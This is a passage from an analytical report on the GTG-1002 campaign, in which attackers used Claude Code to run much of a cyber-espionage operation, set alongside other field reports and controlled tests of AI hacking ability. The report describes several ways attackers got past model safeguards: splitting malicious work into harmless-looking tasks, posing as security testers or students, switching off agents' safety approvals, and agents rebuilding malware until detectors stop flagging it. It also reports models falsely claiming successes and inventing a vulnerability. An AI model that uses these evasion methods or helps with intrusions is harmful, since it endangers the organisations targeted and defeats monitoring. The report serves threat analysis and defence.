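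The GTG-1002 system met part of the attacking half of this definition. It linked the stages of an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft, broke into a few important organisations and left a way back in. Graham's ten-person estimate happens to match the required headcount, though not the months of work. The system fell short on stealth and duration, since Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It is also doubtful that the victims were well defended. IAPS's earlier memo describes the AI as a means of exploiting existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, at scale.

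The campaign clearly did not meet the condition on human direction, or most of the conditions on sustaining itself. People built the infrastructure and hid the traffic, and the operation depended on accounts that Anthropic could close. Many copies of the AI were coordinated automatically, but the attackers' own software did at least some of that coordination.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used a similar standard in February 2026. It repeats Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent and states that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from end to end. Both statements can be true, because an attack that needs even one human approval is not fully automatic. The report lists several weaknesses that kept AI systems from full autonomy, including losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors without help.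 In the GTG-1002 campaign, the framework made up for the first weakness by keeping its own records, and the human operators could make up for the second.

### Independence or output per operator

The right way to measure the AI's role depends on the danger in question. If the danger is an AI system escaping human control, which is MIRI's main concern, the right measure is how independently the AI acted. The campaign is weak evidence of that danger, because people started it, supervised it and supplied everything it ran on.

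For espionage and extortion, the better measure is how much one operator can achieve. A victim loses the same data whether or not a person approved the theft. A state that employs hackers can spare someone for ten minutes of review, but finding enough skilled people to work on every target at once is much harder. If the first timed example is typical, one operator would need between one and five hours to review and approve an attack on all 30 targets. Claude would work for between 30 and 120 hours in total, much of it in parallel, so one person could get through the whole target list in a working day.

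Errors reduce this output, but they would have to be very common to cancel it. If half of Claude's findings are false and an operator needs ten minutes to check each one, a real finding takes twenty minutes on average. If nine in ten are false, it takes 100 minutes, which may still be less than a skilled person would need to find a flaw and write an exploit by hand. These times are a little low, since a false result can take longer to rule out than a true one takes to confirm.

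According to Live Science, most experts agree that the case is significant whether Claude did 50 per cent of the work or 90. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University, for example, thinks Anthropic probably overstated the autonomy but still finds the episode worrying. The concern is fair, but the percentage makes a large difference to the scale of the threat. If people supply a fraction h of the labour, the same staff can take on 1/h times as many targets as they could without automation. That is twice as many at 50 per cent automation, five times at 80 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent. The top of Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 per cent therefore allows twice as many targets as the bottom, and the range as a whole allows two and a half to five times as many as 50 per cent automation.

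Anthropic has itself moved towards this measure, assessing uplift by speed, scale and depth in its September 2026 report. In the operations it describes, people still set the targets and reviewed what to steal. But the company judges that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is again the company's own judgement, with no comparison group.

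Being able to make more attempts doesn't necessarily let attackers breach harder targets. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that tools like Claude clearly give attackers speed and scale, but left open whether they would also make attacks more sophisticated. In this campaign, the attackers used the extra capacity for known methods.

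## Whether the campaign was new and whether outsiders can check it

The attackers' reliance on known methods is also one of the main complaints about Anthropic's report. Critics who say that the methods were old, or that most of the break-ins failed, accept the account as broadly true but dispute its importance. The lack of published evidence is a more basic problem, because outsiders cannot confirm that the campaign happened as Anthropic describes. Some critics also doubt that the attackers were linked to China, and some question how far to trust Anthropic because they see the report as marketing.

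### The missing evidence

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses and domain names the attackers used and the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of their files. A company can search its own records for these, and a match suggests that it is a victim too. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, gives the example of a warning about Chinese espionage from the American government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts, which included detailed indicators. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 has none, so, as Murray points out, defenders can't use it to find out whether the group attacked them.

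Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher based in Britain, made the same complaint and wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn, a pseudonymous specialist in offensive security, who gave a longer list of missing details: the tools, the kind of information stolen, the organisations at risk and any method for recognising an AI agent on a network. The Stack adds that Anthropic did not name any of the open-source tools.

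Jacob Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make the indicators public. Logan Graham told Congress that the recipients included rival AI developers. Private sharing helps to protect the recipients but does little to help the public verify the campaign, because recipients have no duty to report what they find in their own records.

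Investigators can have good reason to withhold indicators, since publishing a server's address alerts attackers that it has been found. Anthropic still published indicators for several other cases in its September 2026 report. One was a Russian espionage operation, and the report noted that Microsoft had already described part of that group's method, so readers can compare the two accounts. The report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so its indicators can't be used to check GTG-1002.

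Outsiders could use indicators to confirm that someone had attacked a network from a particular server on a particular day, but not that an AI model had chosen the commands. File hashes would help little, because the attackers relied on free tools, and a copy of a popular scanner has the same hash whoever runs it. To check the AI's role, outsiders would need the prompts and logs.

The previous month, on 8 October 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a group it calls UTA0388, which The Stack describes as apparently linked to China. Volexity could document the attacks but had to infer the use of AI. It was highly confident that the group used language models because of the pace and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, but it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. In Anthropic's case, the company could observe the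 AI directly, but outsiders have to take its word for the attacks.

Within a day of Anthropic's announcement, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, listed in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* what would make the announcement more credible. He wanted indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, confirmation by a government, outside validation of the attack patterns, and more detail on how Anthropic had detected and handled the campaign.

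Anthropic has since supplied some of the detail, which helps readers picture the campaign but still comes from the company itself. Graham told Congress that Anthropic's automated monitoring includes classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for known suspicious patterns. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues added that the attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools. They also listed three of the group's techniques by their numbers in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue, and wrote that its victims included critical infrastructure, a term Anthropic had not used for them in November.

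American politicians largely accepted the account. In a letter to the National Cyber Director, senators Hassan and Ernst attributed the claim of a "first documented case" to Anthropic, then stated as fact that a well-resourced foreign organisation had used Claude Code. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack by China's government on the United States. Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security describes the targets only as foreign governments and global companies.

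### Old techniques and new ways of organising them

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders already have ways to detect them. He wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new", according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By this standard, an attack is new if it uses a method that defenders have not seen, or at least one that their existing products would miss.

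In its November report, Anthropic considers the campaign new because of how much work a few people could get done with an AI agent linking the stages of many intrusions at once. It does not claim to have found a new attack method, and it describes the attackers' own programming as "integration rather than novel capabilities". Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for this use of an agent. Two campaigns that use the same 30 techniques have the same profile in the catalogue, even if one needs a large team and the other a single operator with an agent.

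Each side is right about the part of the problem it addresses. For a defender watching one network, a product that detects scans still works whether a person or an AI ordered them. But detection helps only if someone reacts in time. Michael Coates, the cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, told Congress that automation lets attackers move much faster from the first break-in to the rest of the network, so defenders often discover an attack when it is already well under way. He added that many major breaches of past decades involved flaws that organisations knew about but had not fixed quickly enough.

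The security specialist Daniel Card mocked the alarm on similar grounds. According to The Stack, he complained that most organisations can't enforce decent passwords or update the servers they know about, and that attackers already wreck them with simple scripts. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers need AI to succeed, but with so many organisations vulnerable to simple attacks, it is also a reason to worry about a system that tries those attacks on many of them at once.

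The components were available before September 2025. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentions Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needs much human intervention and expertise. Earlier that year, researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT and a similar framework to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Murray finds Anthropic's claims unsurprising because many of the tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code was built to do.

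Even if the campaign was predictable, it may have been the first of its kind. CyberScoop describes it as the first publicly known case of a state using such a process in successful attacks. Mike Wilkes compared it to a "hello world" program, the trivial first exercise programmers use to show that a new system works. Anthropic's wording, "first documented case", allows for earlier campaigns that nobody noticed or disclosed. Whether this campaign was the first matters little to the case for limiting AI training.

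### The success rate

Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which Bell puts at 10 to 17 per cent, or three to five organisations. The DeepLearning.AI article argues that so few successes contradict Anthropic's claim to have found a dangerous new ability. Murray suggests that Claude's tendency to report successes it had not achieved may explain the low rate. Bell allows that this kind of weakness in the AI could be the cause, but so could effective defences at the targets.

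A low success rate shows that the system was weak only if human hackers would have done better against the same targets. Anthropic doesn't make this comparison, and public figures for human-run campaigns are sparse. Microsoft (2021) gives some for Nobelium, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds campaign and one of the world's most capable espionage groups. From May to October 2021, Microsoft notified more than 140 technology resellers and service providers that Nobelium had targeted them, and believed that as many as 14 had been compromised, which is a success rate of at most 10 per cent. If GTG-1002 got into three to five of its 30 targets, its success rate was 10 to 17 per cent, at least as high as Nobelium's.

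The comparison is rough, because the two groups attacked different organisations in different years. The unit of counting also matters. Microsoft told 609 customers that Nobelium had attacked them 22,868 times between 1 July and 19 October 2021, with a success rate in the low single digits. That is about 38 attacks per customer. Suppose that the rate was 2 per cent per attack and that each attack was independent of the others. The chance of getting into a given customer would then be

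1 − 0.98^38 ≈ 54 per cent.

A customer that blocks one attack will often block the next, so real attacks aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. But a rate per attack can still be far below a rate per organisation, such as Anthropic's, so anyone comparing campaigns has to know which kind of rate they are looking at.

Thirty targets are also too few for a precise estimate. If four of the 30 attacks succeeded, the rate was 13 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 30 per cent. Even that range assumes the targets were a random sample, which they were not. Anthropic was closing the attackers' accounts during the ten-day investigation, so some attempts may have failed because the attackers lost access to Claude. The reported "handful" of successes includes only the intrusions that Anthropic could confirm.

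Some attackers care more about the number of successes than the rate. A human team that gets into 40 per cent of its targets, but has time for only five, gets two victims, while an automated system that gets into 13 per cent of 30 targets gets about four. This favours automation for criminals, who can make money from almost any victim. Spies who need one ministry's files care much more about their chance of getting into that ministry, and a clumsy failure may alert its defenders.

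### The attribution to China

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for blaming the Chinese state. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group also worked Chinese office hours and apparently observed a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Graham put most weight on technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its access to Claude.

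The working hours are the weakest of these grounds. China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, and although the holiday narrows the list of suspects, a careful impostor could observe it too. The targets don't point only to China either, since many governments would like to read the files of foreign ministries and technology companies. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, particularly if investigators had already tied the same servers to a known Chinese group, but Anthropic has not published it. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. This is milder than the "high confidence" of November 2025, though the difference may only be loose wording.

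China denied the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and without evidence, and added that China opposes hacking and acts against it under its laws. The denial is weak evidence either way, since a government would probably say the same whether or not it was responsible. Lin's complaint about the lack of evidence is fair, judging by the public record.

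Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they have private ones, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are well equipped to catch them. She said she would probably have built something in-house in their position. She concluded that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington that China's hackers could do what people feared. The security researcher known as the Grugq similarly asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

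Graham answered that GTG-1002 probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. That explanation is simpler than the idea that the attackers were sending Washington a message, and it fits better with their efforts to hide behind many accounts and a private network. Hackers who work for a state may also not have access to its best models. Anthropic sees only the attackers who use Claude, so even if most Chinese groups use private models, its records would contain only the exceptions. The Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report also used Claude.

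Even if Anthropic blamed the wrong country, the intrusions still took place, and attribution matters little for judging what the model could do. It matters more for judging uplift (how much the model added to the attackers' own abilities), because the same results from a small criminal gang would be stronger evidence that the attacks succeeded because of the model.

### The charge of marketing

According to heise online, Card dismissed the whole affair as marketing. A security consultant quoted by The Stack as "Kostas T" rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" because Anthropic had advertised its AI's usefulness for intrusions without giving defenders any indicators of compromise. Some critics also accused the company of seeking favourable regulation.

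Anthropic's record gives some support to the suspicion of exaggeration. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, claimed in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. The GTG-1002 announcement also contained an error, the inflated request rate. Bell repeated that rate in his column when he asked how the attackers had paid for so much computation.

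Inventing the whole campaign, though, would have been risky. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities and shared indicators with competitors, any of whom could expose a fabricated attack. Graham repeated the account to Congress, where knowingly lying is a crime. Seun Ajao, who suspects exaggeration, told Live Science that several details "ring true", including that the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks, that they had to correct the AI's false findings and that few break-ins succeeded. Anthropic would have had little reason to include the last two in a story invented to advertise its product, because they make the product look less capable.

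These safeguards work much less well against exaggeration, since neither victims nor rival developers can see how much of the work Claude did.

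## Other field evidence of AI-run intrusions

AI companies have reported operations comparable to GTG-1002 by Russian spies, extortionists and a lone political activist, and security firms have found others by reading servers that attackers left open to the internet. The AI's role varies widely. In many cases, it advised the attackers or wrote code that they then used themselves. It ran the operation, as Claude largely did for GTG-1002, only where it issued commands against the victims' systems and used the results to choose the next command.

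### What AI companies reported in 2025

The nearest precedent is a criminal case reported three months earlier, in August 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described an extortionist, labelled GTG-2002, who had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, as GTG-1002 did, and gave it a file of standing instructions. In the file, the criminal claimed to be testing networks under support contracts and set out preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access servers for weak points, collected passwords inside victims' networks and disguised a tunnelling program to get it past Microsoft's antivirus software. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' finances to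 work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

Claude ran much of this operation. Anthropic says it made strategic decisions, such as which data to take, that GTG-1002's operators mostly made themselves. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But Anthropic describes Claude as "providing guidance" in real time during the break-ins, so a person may have carried out some of the steps.

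The scaffolding also seems to have been much simpler than GTG-1002's, since Anthropic mentions little beyond Claude Code, common tools and the instruction file. In a simulated example of the criminal's requests, Claude moves on to the next victim after finishing with one. One person with an off-the-shelf agent could apparently work through many targets without building a custom framework.

The August report also covers state-linked groups. One Chinese group used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Claude advised the group and wrote code for it, building scanners, tuning password attacks and helping to plan movement through networks. It contributed to 12 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, nearly as many as the 13 in the GTG-1002 campaign, so the number of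 tactics an attacker uses AI for is a poor guide to how independently the AI worked.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows that state hackers can operate without Claude. A North Korean group that attacks software developers through fake job offers had four accounts. Anthropic banned two of them before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. Its campaign has still compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers, though it may have had help from another company's model.

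OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking hackers who had used ChatGPT for advice and code. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian speakers asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. OpenAI states that its models ran none of the Russian speakers' tools. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given any of the three groups new offensive abilities.

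The Chinese-speaking accounts overlapped with UTA0388, the group that Volexity had inferred was using AI. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Volexity saw the group's attacks and OpenAI saw its prompts, a kind of confirmation that GTG-1002 still lacks. But the AI's role was modest. ChatGPT drafted phishing emails in several languages and helped debug tools for a group that OpenAI considers technically competent but unsophisticated.

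Eight days before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described Chinese, Iranian and North Korean state groups that used Gemini, Google's model, for advice and code. One suspected Chinese group asked for help at several stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to extracting data. Some attackers got past refusals by posing as students or as contestants in a hacking competition, much as GTG-1002 posed as a security firm.

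The Russian state group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that prompted the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the victim's computer to write Windows commands for collecting documents and system information. The malware then ran those commands unchecked. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen malware use AI to write code during a live intrusion before. But the attackers had fixed the prompts in advance, so the model did not decide what to steal or where to go next, and an ordinary script could have contained the same commands.

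Google's next assessment covered the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic published its GTG-1002 report. The February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said Google had not yet seen a state group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's account, since Google cannot see what people do with Claude, and Anthropic reported no new attack techniques. Google caught the Chinese group APT31, however, trying out Hexstrike, the package that connects AI agents to security tools, and asking Gemini to analyse test results from specific American targets.

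### Operations since GTG-1002

By May 2026 Google's assessment had changed. That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which also draws on incident investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes the model as taking an active part in attacks and no longer just a passive adviser. Its example is a suspected Chinese attacker who used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the targets' exposed systems and chose which scanning tool to use next, while the other looked for vulnerabilities and tested them. The AI ran the early stages of an attack, but Google does not describe a completed break-in.

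The analysts also found criminals preparing to use a zero-day in a popular administration tool, and they have high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit it. The exploit's code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. GTG-1002 had relied on known methods, so this would be a more advanced use of AI. However, the flaw only let attackers skip the second step of a login, so they still needed a valid password.

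Anthropic made the broadest claim in September 2026, when it wrote that the operating model of November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Its main espionage example is GTG-20006, which it links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's newer name for the Nobelium group behind the SolarWinds campaign. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) states that this campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes targets of planning and reconnaissance as well as of live attacks. The confirmed thefts are still serious. The group took email from at least eight organisations, the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency.

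GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product flagged a file, the agents changed and rebuilt the file until the product stopped flagging it. Other automated workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them, and people stepped in mainly to refine these workflows. Inside victims' networks, Claude ran commands, collected credentials and moved between machines, but a person chose each target.

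The case is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled, because this group was among the world's best before it had AI. AI probably made it faster. Defenders could once slow such a group down by updating their products to detect its malware, which forced its programmers to write new malware. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace the malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it.

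Anthropic describes intrusions by several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (digital passes that keep users signed in) for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

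The three-hour takeover is better evidence of what the AI could do than the number of tokens. A single provider's database can hold the tokens of many customers, and a simple script can copy them. But an attacker in an unfamiliar system has to find out how it is set up before finding a way to full control. That kind of work used to need a skilled person.

The activist's case suggests uplift more strongly. In spring 2026 a single French speaker used Claude, through access keys stolen from paying customers, to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Claude managed sub-agents that did reconnaissance and reviewed code, and it helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list, or a third, compared with 10 to 17 per cent for GTG-1002. However, a think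 tank's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company. Anthropic doesn't say what the activist could have done without AI.

Anthropic's cases range from attackers using Claude in conversation to help build malware and phishing kits, to agents attacking several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so automation is not what makes a single break-in severe. It mainly lets attackers carry out more attacks.

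All of the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to help with harmful tasks. Some attackers wanted a better model. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release version of Claude, all without success. The group had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim. The harm in Anthropic's report therefore came from models below the company's best, and a limit on only stronger models would not have covered them.

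### What attackers left on open servers

Outside investigators can't read an AI company's logs, but attackers sometimes leave their own records where anyone can download them. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io searched the internet for servers that gave the same distinctive response as those controlling a known piece of malware. It found 13, all in Hong Kong. Its analysts read the files on two and identified the others by technical fingerprints, according to Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026).

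One server held 2,431 files, including exploit scripts, stolen data and hundreds of AI output files. The AI sessions ran from 8 to 12 June. Claude Code executed the commands and kept the sessions going, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did the reasoning and wrote scripts. Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", but Claude Code is a program that users can connect to other companies' models. Anthropic may have supplied only the program, with DeepSeek's model making all the decisions. In that case, the prompts would never have reached Anthropic, and its monitoring could not have caught them.

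The attackers broke into a Thai government system, an Afghan government application and two Taiwanese companies. Against American targets, Hunt.io found only scanning and unfinished copies of government web pages, apparently meant for stealing passwords. Hunt.io considers China the likely origin of the attacks but names no group.

The AI's share of the break-ins is uncertain. Hunt.io found traces of AI in reconnaissance, exploit development and phishing, but also signs of human involvement. Someone had typed test entries into the Thai database, and inconsistent file names suggested that several operators had worked independently. The case is strong evidence that attackers had built AI into a successful espionage campaign, but weaker evidence that AI ran it.

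Another operator's framework let them switch to a different company's model if one company closed their account. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes the framework, SecFlow, which turned a campaign's goals into tasks for specialised agents. It offered five model profiles, including ones for Claude and DeepSeek, and inserted the chosen model's name and internet address when it started an agent.

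The most detailed outside record of an AI attacking on its own describes a failed attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which a Chinese-speaking hacker gave a task to Hermes, an open-source agent running on a DeepSeek model. The investigators found no human instructions after the first. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and one vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a setting that the target had switched off.

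The agent then compared ten types of product and chose n8n, a program for automating office work, because it was widespread and had a severe published flaw. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 installations in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It noticed only afterward that the exploit needed a public web form, which none of the three had. It then scanned more than 50 other installations, also without success.

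The same hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. This is the closest the field evidence comes to comparing an AI with its own operator, but the comparison isn't fair, because the hacker used different flaws and the agent had tried only two products when the record ended. The hacker may also have used AI in the manual work, having given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, access to the folders where the exploits were kept. Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, since less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable, but the agent didn't break into any system even though it could choose targets and change its plan without help.

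In other cases, AI supported a criminal operation that ordinary software could largely carry out. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server holding more than 13,000 files. Its owner used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, to fix problems, coordinate work and improve a system for attacking many victims at once. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports more than 900 successful exploits and dates the server's activity to September 2025 or earlier, so it was already running during the GTG-1002 campaign. A mass scanner can reach such totals with little intelligence, and the AI seems to have contributed mainly by building and maintaining the scanner.

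A Chinese-speaking cryptocurrency thief gave AI a larger role. According to CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise*, the thief ran Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents with every safety approval switched off, and gave them orders through Telegram.

### How common AI-run intrusions are

These cases show that attackers other than GTG-1002 have handed much of an intrusion to AI, but not how often this happens. The best figures come from the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed. Of these, 560 (67.3 per cent) used Claude to write malware, while 6.5 per cent used it for lateral movement. About 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so most of these attackers had an agent that could run commands, but they used it mainly to prepare their tools.

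The 6.5 per cent is a rough guide to the share of AI-run intrusions. It may include accounts that only asked for advice on lateral movement, and it excludes any attack in which Claude broke into one web server, took the data and went no further. The sample also favours long operations, because an account had to contain enough detail to be classified, and a long operation leaves more detail than a few questions about malware. The true share among all of Anthropic's banned hackers could therefore be lower.

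Use is trending towards more serious activity. Between the first and second halves of the year that ended in March 2026, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 to 56 per cent. Use of Claude to develop tools fell by 12 per cent, while its use to list the accounts on a victim's system, which attackers do once they are inside, rose by 8.9 per cent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is shares of a sample, which can rise even if the total doesn't.

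Figures from one developer don't cover activity on other models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, where it called itself only one part of a larger ecosystem.

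The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, expected even this partial view to disappear because attackers would be running models on their own machines within a year. That was too early for many attackers, since Russian spies and ShinyHunters affiliates were still using Claude in 2026. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated had moved to DeepSeek but used its online service, so the company could have seen the prompts. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no such record with any developer.

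Outsiders' evidence has a different bias, because most of it comes from attackers careless enough to leave a server open. These attackers may be less skilled than average, and their use of AI may be unrepresentative. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed the server by sharing the hacker's whole home folder in response to an order. If agents often make such mistakes, attackers who rely on agents will be overrepresented among those investigators find.

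Companies' choices about what to publish also skew the evidence. They describe their most striking cases, which makes AI-run attacks look more typical than they are, while attacks that use private models may never become public. Nobody knows which error is larger. Claude is prominent in this record partly because Anthropic was willing to publish. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that some news coverage would dwell on Claude's role without mentioning that the public knew of these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. Agranovich expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless they have an incentive or a legal duty to continue.

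## What controlled tests show about AI hacking ability

Field reports show what attackers did with an AI model, but nobody can rerun a real attack with a different model or without one. In a controlled test, researchers can give several models the same target under the same conditions. They can then check whether the models of autumn 2025 could do what Anthropic reported, and how much more later models can do.

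### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest design is the single challenge, known as capture the flag. Testers hide secret text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw, and a model passes if it retrieves the text. The challenges in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, cover code analysis, cryptography and network components such as firewalls. Single challenges are cheap to run and easy to mark, but each tests one skill in isolation and always contains a flaw to find. The older sets have also become too easy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in solve rates from 6 to over 75 per cent within twenty months.

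A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to combine many skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Long chains like this are unforgiving. If every step is necessary and succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of finishing is q^32:

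0.95^32 ≈ 19 per cent; 0.99^32 ≈ 72 per cent.

A small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A human operator who helps when the model gets stuck can have the same effect, but in most range tests the model works alone.

Researchers can also combine results from many tasks into a time horizon. They estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a fixed rate, often half the time. AISI concluded in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling within months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A time horizon makes models easy to compare across years, but it depends on which tasks the testers chose and how accurately they estimated human completion times. AISI added that the trend doesn't show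 how models would perform against defended company networks.

Scores also depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation the models used while attacking improved their performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Testers often cap the number of steps an agent can take, and AISI has warned that standard test settings may now underestimate what models can do. Extra attempts also help, since a model with a 10 per cent chance of success has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

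Controlled tests can overstate or understate AI hacking ability. Most test ranges have nobody watching for intruders, which makes them easier than a well-run network. But a model working alone, with simple scaffolding and a fixed budget, may do worse than the same model used by a determined attacker.

### Whether the models of autumn 2025 were able to do it

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so the attackers almost certainly used an earlier model, such as Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5's test scores therefore probably overstate what the attackers' model could do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the new model's abilities and risks, compares it with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1.

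On single challenges, these models were good but not expert. Anthropic tested them on 37 challenges from Cybench, a public set taken from hacking competitions. Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80 per cent of these when given 30 attempts at each, about 20 percentage points more than earlier models. It was more likely to solve a challenge in one attempt than Opus 4.1 was in ten. But on 23 harder challenges developed with Irregular, every model scored close to zero at the expert level. This fits the reported campaign, in which Claude applied known methods with standard tools and didn't need to do anything an expert would find difficult.

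The results from simulated networks are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic tested the models on nine networks of 25 to 50 machines each, and gave them only a command line on Kali Linux. At least one model obtained a critical asset, such as a database, on only four of the networks. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to take every critical asset on a 30-machine network running web software with a known flaw. But it was unreliable even where it could succeed, and on one network it succeeded in two of five attempts.

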